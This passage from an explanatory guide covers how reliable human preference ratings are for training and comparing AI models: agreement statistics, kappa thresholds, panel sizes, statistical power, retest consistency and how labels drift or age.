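Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 76%.

| Agreement | Kappa if raters choose both options equally often | Kappa if both raters choose one option 80% of the time | How often each rater is right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | −0.16 | 76% |
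| 73% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 95% |

The equation has a second solution. Two raters who are each right only 16% of the time would also agree 73% of the time. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether raters usually know the answer or usually have it backwards, like those who believed the myth about the Great Wall.

Raters' errors are rarely independent, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every rater gets the easy half of the pairs right and guesses on the hard half. Two raters will then agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula implies that each rater is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 75%.

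Raters can also agree because the same thing misleads them. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and the company had not expected them to check facts very carefully. Suppose something similar misleads every rater on 20% of pairs, and they make independent mistakes on the rest. They could then agree on 73% of pairs but be right on only 63%.

The formula also assumes that both raters are equally accurate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. If the two groups were equally accurate, each was right about 76% of the time. But if the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowd workers were right only 66% of the time.

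Often, neither answer is clearly right. In one post used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a bride dreaded shopping for a dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary said she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but missed the main point of the post. Four workers preferred the first summary and three the second. The paper uses this example to show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and it makes little sense to say that either group made an error. If 70% of people prefer one answer as a matter of taste, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time. Putting 58% into the formula gives back 70%, which is the size of the majority and not a measure of mistakes.

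### What published studies have found

The best-known agreement figures from early RLHF look similar but compare different groups of people. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their hired raters 77% of the time. Anthropic's 63% figure is for agreement between researchers and crowd workers, so it doesn't directly measure how often two crowd workers agreed. Anthropic had also excluded pairs on which a crowd worker reported only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier.

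In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students rejudged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. Two students judged each pair, and each could choose either answer or neither. They gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as a match with anything, but chance alone would produce about 68% under that rule, given how often the students used each option.

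Dsouza and Kovatchev also removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. However, removing disagreements raises agreement automatically, even if the raters were guessing. A developer would need new ratings of the remaining pairs to find out whether their labels are more dependable.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent agreement on general questions. Three doctoral students with similar backgrounds judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed between 76.7% and 80.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues give 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work. The answers came from 65 language models, some more than 400 times as large as others, so many of the pairs may have been easy to judge.

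How often raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts on each pair. They agreed 71.4% of the time overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle emotional conversations, three raters agreed on the better answer only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 74.6% of the time on a yes-or-no question about the same material.

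Raters can also agree more when they judge each quality separately instead of combining several in a single choice. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.7% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, 69.0% when they judged helpfulness separately, and 66.5% when they judged safety separately.

Readers judging fiction can agree little more often than chance would predict. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories and agreed on the better one 51.9% of the time, with an alpha of about 0.04. But as a group, they favoured stories by the reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) in two of the three model comparisons, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. As with the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers, the comparison between models can be reliable even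 though single verdicts are unreliable.

Averages can also hide differences between raters, as Artstein argues in a survey chapter on agreement. The overall alpha in *PADMÉ* was 0.35, but kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. In *AttuneBench*, one pair agreed 49.1% of the time and another 62.6%. The two raters who agreed least were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. The researchers point to this demographic difference, but with only three raters the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

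A model can match human raters more often than they match each other, though researchers sometimes treat human agreement as a limit on how well a model can do. The research-report study calls its 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. Under the independence assumption, 71.4% agreement implies that each expert was right 83% of the time, so a model that always chose the right report would match a given expert 83% of the time. The same applies when the choice is a matter of taste. If 70% of people prefer one report, two people agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches 70% of them. The remaining gap may therefore be due more to the model, and less to ambiguous reports, than the study suggests.

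For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 answers by AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 model, used as an automated grader, agreed more closely with the human average (alpha of 0.58) than individual workers did with the average of the other workers (0.32 on average). This supports using o3 in place of one crowd worker, but it does not show that o3 would be better than the average of five workers.

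All these figures come from research teams that chose to publish them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of the model's human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Agreement among raters for current commercial models could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers in computational linguistics to adopt kappa from content analysis. Many of them also follow a rule of thumb that treats 0.8 as good, 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable, and anything lower as suspect. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the rule to a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff. He intended it for content analysts, who often looked for correlations between two things they had coded by hand, such as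 an article's topic and its tone. Krippendorff observed that these correlations tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. He also warned that the disagreements had to be random.

Another common scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". They offered these terms as benchmarks for discussing a medical example and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The research-report study uses their scale to call its kappa of 0.43 moderate, but that doesn't show that the raters' labels are good enough for any particular use.

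Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule on artificial data whose true labels they knew. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, added errors to imitate human raters, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern well even when kappa was very low. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network reproduced that bias. It then scored well on test labels with the same bias, so its score overstated its accuracy. When the true pattern was weak, this happened even with kappa above 0.8.

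Training data can therefore be bad despite a high kappa, or good despite a low one. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) reached the same conclusion about standard agreement measures from a project in which people labelled word meanings. Preference data would nearly always fail the 0.8 test. When two options are chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement, and InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. In the summarisation study, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

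Looking for patterns in the disagreements is more useful. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two raters' labels are related on the items where they disagreed. This test can't work with only two options, because the labels on those items are always opposite, but a developer can check the disagreements against a visible feature such as length. Suppose that on the 54 prompts where the two raters disagreed earlier, the first chose the longer answer 45 times. If length played no part, the number should be close to 27. Either the first rater favours long answers or the second favours short ones, and a reward model could learn either habit. If both raters favoured long answers equally, they would agree more often, and this check would not reveal the preference.

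## Working out how many judgments a decision needs

Collecting more judgments can offset much of the random disagreement between raters. How many a developer needs depends on whether it wants to label one pair of answers correctly, estimate a model's average score, or find out which of two models is better. Three raters may be too few to settle the label for a single pair, while one rater per pair can be enough to compare two models over a thousand pairs.

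### The label on one item

The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability grows as raters are added:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater's scores, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first and make independent errors.

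Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. For spoken answers, one listener's scores had a reliability of 0.31, measured by the intraclass correlation. The formula gives 3 × 0.31 / (1 + 2 × 0.31), or 0.57, for three listeners and 0.80 for nine. Two more listeners would add only 0.03. One reader's scores had a reliability of 0.24, so nine readers reach 0.74, and it would take 13 to reach 0.80. (The gap between reading and listening could be due to chance.)

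These figures are averages over easy and hard pairs. When an AI model gave the two answers very different scores, a single rater chose the full panel's favourite on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the model scored them almost equally, a single rater did so on only 49% to 52%, which is no better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues therefore suggest two raters for the clear pairs and three for the rest. That may be enough for bulk training data, but the average of three raters has a reliability of only about 0.49, which is low for a reference standard.

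The reader and listener panels chose the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of the mismatches are noise, since agreement rose without the close pairs, but the format also changed people's preferences in different directions on different prompts. So a company building a voice assistant would learn little about its close calls by doubling the number of readers.

When raters choose between two answers, developers often take a majority vote. If each of three raters is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each rater is right 84% of the time, the rate implied by 73% agreement, the majority of three is right 93% of the time and the majority of five is right 97% of the time. Voting helps much less when raters are barely better than chance. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority of three is right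 only 57% of the time.

Adding raters also helps less when they share errors. Suppose each rater is again right 84% of the time, but all of them make the same mistake on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest. A majority of three is then right 89% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 90%.

When a developer uses the labels to check an automated grader, a small panel can make the grader look less accurate than it is. Suppose the grader is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. It would agree with a single rater who is right 84% of the time on only 77% of pairs. It would agree with the majority of three such raters on 85% of pairs, and with the majority of five on 87%. A second grader that is right 80% of the time would agree with the single rater on 70% of pairs. The better grader still scores higher, but by 7 points instead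 of 10, so the difference takes more pairs to detect.

The right panel size depends on the task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with kappas from 0.09 to 0.94. A second rater adds little when kappa is near 0.94, but even a large panel may not settle individual labels when it is near 0.09.

### The average score of a model

Suppose a developer applies the earlier release rule, an average score of at least 5 out of 7, and collects one score for each of 1,000 answers. The variances are the same as before: 2.0 for answers, 0.5 for raters' strictness and 1.5 for the rest. If five raters score 200 answers each, the average has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.63. The margin falls to about ±0.23 if 50 raters score 20 answers each.

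The difference comes from the raters' strictness. It adds 0.5 divided by the number of raters to the variance of the average, however many answers each rater scores. With five raters, it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

An average can be very stable even when individual labels are not. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They used 258 conversations and four positions, from before the answer to after it, which gave six pairs of positions per conversation. Annotators answered six questions about each pair, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. The dataset has one judgment for each question about each pair in each condition, or 18,576 in total.

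Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated each position's popularity in each half. The split-half reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

Such a result could arise even if individual preferences were much weaker than one might infer from these numbers. Suppose the four positions win 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of their comparisons, so that even the most popular position loses more than a third. Half the conversations provide 387 comparisons for each position, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 5 points. The win rates from the two halves would then have a correlation of about 0.95, and the Spearman-Brown formula, with k = 2, gives 0.97 for the full dataset.

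The benchmark is therefore good evidence of which positions people prefer on average, though a correlation between two sets of four numbers can be high just because one position is clearly unpopular. Each question has only one label, so the benchmark can't show how often a second person would agree on a particular pair.

### The comparison of two models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a new model to an old one. If the models are equally good, the new one should win about 50% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. A two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference in one out of 20 such studies. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers often aim for 80%.

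With n independent judgments, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5 / √n. The result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To get there 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
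|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula also gives the smallest win rate a finished study could have detected, which is about 58% with 300 judgments and 80% power. If the study finds no significant difference, the new model could still be slightly better or slightly worse.

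Lee (2026) argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that developers often conclude two models are equal when their study was too small to detect a difference. The paper draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two models. In the paper's worked example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study would need about 731 judgments for 90% power, but Arena comparisons typically have at most 500.

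Planning ahead is sound advice, but a pilot this small gives a poor estimate of the effect size. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, 66 judgments would be enough, but if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. A developer would do better to choose in advance the smallest win rate that would change its decision. For example, if a 52% win rate would not justify the cost of a new model but 55% would, the study should be large enough to detect a 55% win rate.

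Lee also claims that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. The paper's results don't support this for Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, only six had win rates within 10 points of 50%. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, which about 26 judgments would detect. On a similar site for code, 27 of 66 pairs had win rates that close to 50%, but the analysis included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, so many of these margins are very uncertain.

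There is good evidence that small improvements take hundreds or thousands of judgments to detect. This probably matters more to a developer comparing successive versions of its own model than to visitors comparing unrelated models on a public website.

Choosing prompts more cleverly may not help much. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of distributing the judgments among them does substantially better than following the natural mix. If most of the difference shows up in a few types, a developer can screen all types first and then concentrate the judgments on those few. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, this raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

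The paper also recommends curated prompts because they supposedly produce larger margins, but its evidence for this is weak. The margins it reports for MT-Bench are slightly smaller than those for Chatbot Arena at the median and below it. It also finds that results vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt received just one vote per pair of models, so differences between prompts can't be separated from differences between voters.

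Ties usually increase the number of judgments required, because they don't favour either model. In the closest Arena pairs, the median tie rate was 21%. At that rate, getting 785 decisive judgments would take about 990 in total.

The other adjustment is for judgments that are not independent. If each rater judges 20 pairs and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times what it would be if the judgments were independent. The developer then needs about 1,530 judgments instead of 785. Lee found almost no effect from correlation within prompts, but we can infer little from that about correlation within raters.

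### More items or more raters per item

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 judgments to compare two models. It could ask one person about each of 1,000 prompts, or five people about each of 200. The variance of the win rate is:

V(prompts) / N + V(rest) / (N × K)

Judgments comparing two models vary partly because one model does better on some prompts than on others, and partly for other reasons. Adding prompts reduces the error from both sources, while adding raters per prompt reduces only the error from the second. Suppose the variances are 0.05 for differences between prompts and 0.20 for everything else. With 1,000 judgments, the standard error is 1.6 points if they are spread over 1,000 prompts with one rater each, and 2.1 points if they are spread over 200 prompts with five raters each. A developer with a fixed number of judgments should therefore use as many prompts as possible.

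*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. For the same budget, studies with one rating per document consistently produced more stable rankings of systems than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

When prompts are expensive, it is better to collect more ratings on each one. The best number of raters per prompt, K, is √(V(rest) / V(prompts) × c), where c is the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of a rating. If V(rest) / V(prompts) is 4 and writing a specialist task costs nine times as much as rating an answer, K is √(4 × 9), or six raters per task.

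The answer can also change if the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated two models that label items such as social media comments. One model's labels followed the same pattern as people's, and the other's were slightly worse. The researchers looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reveal the difference. The simulation is most relevant to choosing an automated grader, because its models imitate raters rather than write answers for raters to compare.

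When the researchers scored the models on how often they matched the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best on the three largest datasets, with budgets of 1,000 to 2,500 labels. They also scored the models on total variation, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the share of people who say yes and the share of model responses that do. If 60% of people call a comment toxic but 40% of the model's responses do, total variation is 0.2. For this measure, the best designs had 80 to 140 raters per item and needed only 500 to 1,000 labels.

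Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. That is good advice for measuring the spread of opinion, but many simple comparisons between models need fewer raters. Some of the most efficient designs also contain only six to eight items. They worked in a simulation where the weaker model was generally worse, but eight items could easily miss a real model's failure on medical questions if it did well on everything else.

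The original simulation also treated ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real ratings instead. In one dataset, comments came in batches of 20, each rated by the same people. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed for majority-label accuracy from 500 to 2,500, still with one rater per comment.

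On the other two datasets, however, 40 and 100 raters per item worked best for the same measure in the follow-up, with budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 labels, whereas one or two had worked best in the earlier simulation. Both studies used these budgets to detect a fairly large difference between models. In the follow-up, 30% of the weaker model's responses were altered at random. Neither study provides a rule a developer can copy, but Google has released the original simulator, so a developer with a few hundred items that many people have rated could first try different designs on its own data.

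### Rankings of several models

A ranking can become stable before the scores behind it are precise. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. They checked how few raters would reproduce the final order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation reached 0.95 with about 100 raters when ranking seven systems and 200 when ranking five. With 200 raters, reaching 0.95 took about 1,000 different sentences.

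The threshold may partly explain the seemingly odd result that five systems would need more raters than seven. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven lowers the correlation to 0.96, which still passes, but the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.90, which fails. A hundred raters would also mean a large study, with about 6,300 comparisons at the average of about 63 per rater.

Even the full dataset could not separate second place from third. The two systems were 5.5 points apart. If the scale works like the usual Elo scale from chess, the second-place system would win 50.8% of comparisons against the third. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 32,000 direct comparisons between the two.

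## Testing whether judgments stay the same over time

To learn whether raters would give the same answers a week later, a developer has to ask them again. Adding raters narrows the margin of error around a result, but it doesn't show this.

### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers on several issues were close to random. He concluded that many people had no opinion on those issues but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that even sophisticated people give them on questions they have never considered.

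The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995. People often don't have a preference ready, so they construct one when asked, using whichever considerations come to mind. For example, a rater might compare a cautious answer and a blunt one to a user who wants to quit their job. She picks the cautious answer on Monday because she is thinking about the user's rent, then picks the blunt one on Thursday because the caution seems tiresome. She cares about both considerations, so her choices carry some information, but one choice doesn't reliably predict the next.

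A developer should treat a rater who answers at random differently from one with a weak preference. Random labels are worthless for training, but if a rater picks the cautious answer 75% of the time, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on her weak preference can be defensible. Repeating each question once barely distinguishes the two. A rater choosing at random between two answers gives the same one twice 50% of the time, and the rater with the weak preference does so 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Over 20 repeated questions, that is about 10 matches compared with 12 or 13.

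Raters can defend choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to share the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

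The experiment is weaker evidence against the original choices than it may seem, because participants saw only one answer on the second page and many may have trusted it. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had not objected to any of them described the trick afterwards. Wu measured whether people objected, not whether they would choose differently a second time. However, the result shows that a fluent written reason is poor evidence of a settled preference. People's reasons for swapped answers were as long as their reasons for answers they had chosen, and took about as long to write.

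### Three ways to ask again

In a hidden repeat, a rater sees the same item again later, mixed in with new ones so that they don't recognise it. If their judgment changes, the cause could be a non-attitude, a constructed preference or a lapse of attention.

Rewording a question tests whether a rater responds to its meaning or just its wording. The two versions have to mean the same thing, which is harder than it sounds. For example, "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because a careful rater could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

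Reversing the order of two answers catches raters who favour one side of the screen. Someone who always clicks on the left answer would pass every hidden repeat in the original order and fail every reversed one. Suppose a developer repeats 100 pairs in their original order, and raters choose the same answer as before on 88. On another 100 pairs with the sides swapped, they choose the same answer as before on 70. The 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance, so position probably influences their choices.

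### Contradictions in two public datasets

Most preference datasets can't support any of these checks, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used accidental repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

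To find similar prompts, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where no one had rated identical prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

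Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical answers. Nearly all the others were different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater may well score differently. In a robustness check in the same paper, also with a cut-off of 0.9, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and found 54.9% of them inconsistent. They describe this as a wider pool but don't explain how it differs from the original 683 pairs.

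The PluriHarms figure counts many expected differences as inconsistencies. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt is more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the second to score higher. Going by the definitions in their appendix, raters' scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction about 106 times. So about 44% of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons were probably sensible judgments.

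Each of the three other pairs contains two wordings of the same request, and these pairs provide better evidence. In 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

These changes matter most when they move the average. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65 across 91 raters, so the wording shifted the group as a whole, and recruiting more raters would not remove the difference. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since one version arguably sounds slightly less dangerous. Individual scores were just as unstable on two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, where 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. But those changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

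### What the exact repeats show

The most direct evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same polite greeting and offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could not see what preference would produce such scores. They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of these, the same person gave both 87 and 54 to an answer that avoided taking a position on whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could reasonably see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four cases (9%) suggested confusion about the task, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words. In the last case, a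 political question, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers assigned these categories by interpreting other people's scores, and nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The coding also makes one of the main findings nearly inevitable. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether a preference about such content was plausible. Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that raters sometimes chose the middle of the scale just to move on.

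The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and don't report how many exact repeats had closer scores. Forty-four failures would be alarming out of 50 exact repeats but a minor nuisance out of 1,000. The greeting alone probably accounts for three of the 44, since any two of its three scores form an inconsistent pair.

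### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how removing the less consistent raters affects the harm labels in PluriHarms. This time, they measured inconsistency by theme. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They divided this by the variance of an equal number of the same rater's scores, picked at random. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as across all themes.

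The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then drew five raters at a time and used their majority vote on whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but it doesn't connect these counts to the 18.6%. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the two counts together would be 18.7% of prompts and the 17 alone would be 11%.

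This measure can penalise good judgment. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 10 to every prompt about privacy. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Another rater judges each prompt on its merits and gives 10 to the mildest and 90 to the worst in both themes. His ratio is about 1, so he counts as inconsistent, even if he would repeat every score if asked again.

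The result shows that harm labels depend on who is on the panel, which matters to anyone using panels of five, but it doesn't establish that removing these raters makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data and describe the effect on trained models as an open question. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, so a developer could not screen for it at recruitment.

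### What planned retests have found

Planned retests avoid the problem of near-matches, but those with chatbot answers have been small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer on 51 pairs (68.0%). They were consistent on 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and on 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

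As with agreement between two raters, a repeat rate of 68% can arise in two different ways. People might prefer one output in every pair and record that preference correctly 80% of the time, or they might be certain about 36% of the pairs and guess at random on the other 64%. In the first case, asking again and averaging will improve all the labels, but in the second, the developer would do better to find the pairs people guess on and drop them. Both estimates ignore changes to "about the same", which the study counted as failures to repeat.

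The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because the slight ones were so unstable. That is reasonable, but the strong labels are noisy too. If people have a usual choice for every pair, a 73.9% repeat rate implies that each strong judgment matches that choice about 85% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual choice would then score about 85% on the test, so the reward model's 72.8% looks better than it would if 100% were achievable.

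The largest of these retests, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had people choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the left and right sides and the order of the details shuffled. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second.

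In the second study, when nearly everyone agreed on a patient, individuals made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. In one such pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no such dependant. The patients also differed in weight and ability to work. Choices split 53% to 47%, but each person made their usual choice about 86% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 60%, because 10 or 20 coin tosses usually don't split evenly. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly stable views.

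These percentages are higher than a repeat rate would be because they count how often people made their more frequent choice. Someone who does so 86% of the time would give the same answer on two random occasions about 76% of the time. Misclicks probably explain very little of the changes in people's answers. In the second study, people saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. People changed their minds more often on pairs they found difficult.

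People can also be very consistent in their own scores and still disagree with each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to score pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 on different types of similarity. Each person scored three of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order, giving 24 repeats for each type. No score moved by more than one point, and for similarity of meaning, 19 of the 24 scores were identical. But raters agreed with each other least on similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form.

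The contrast is a little less stark when both kinds of agreement are measured the same way. Two different raters scored meaning within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, while raters who scored an item again were within one point of their own earlier score 100% of the time. Some raters may have remembered their scores, because the repeats came as few as 12 items after the originals, probably about ten minutes at the study's pace. Still, the raters seem to have applied different standards consistently, so asking the same eight people again would not bring their scores closer together.

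### How standards drift

All these retests took place within about two weeks. Labelling projects can last for months, and over that time raters' judgments may shift in a consistent direction.

Scores can change because the rater learns what to look for. Suppose someone scoring research summaries notices on the thirtieth one that the model invents page numbers. They start checking every reference and give a 4 to summaries they would previously have given a 6. Researchers call this criteria drift. The later scores are probably better, but if the rater unknowingly rescored an earlier summary, the change would count as inconsistency.

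Criteria drift can distort a comparison if the developer shows raters all the old model's answers before the new model's. If raters become half a point stricter along the way, the new model will seem half a point worse than it is. Mixing the two models' answers in random order removes most of this distortion, and having raters score their first 20 items again at the end shows how far their standards have moved.

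Boerstler and colleagues found signs of such changes in the kidney study. They fitted statistical models to each person's choices in different sessions, and the models' predictions differed significantly between sessions. This suggests that some people changed how they weighed the patients' details. But their main stability score doesn't distinguish this from wavering. Someone who picks patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five gets the same 50% score as someone who alternates throughout. A developer should look at the order of the changes as well as their number. One lasting switch may mean that the rater has learned something, while repeated switches suggest that the rater found the options nearly equal or chose at random.

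### How labels age

A label can also go out of date even when the rater's standards stay the same. Raters in 2025 who preferred an answer calling Spain the reigning European football champions were right, but their label may be wrong after the 2028 final. Tastes can change much faster, as with the GPT‑4o update that users liked in a short test but OpenAI withdrew within days. Ratings of Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and vote on, can shift too.

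Models change as well. A label from 2022 may correctly record which of two clumsy answers was better, but a current model rarely writes answers like those. A reward model trained on such labels has to score good answers using what it learned from clumsy ones. Asking the original raters again would not reveal this problem, since they might confirm every label. The developer has to compare the old answers with the current model's.

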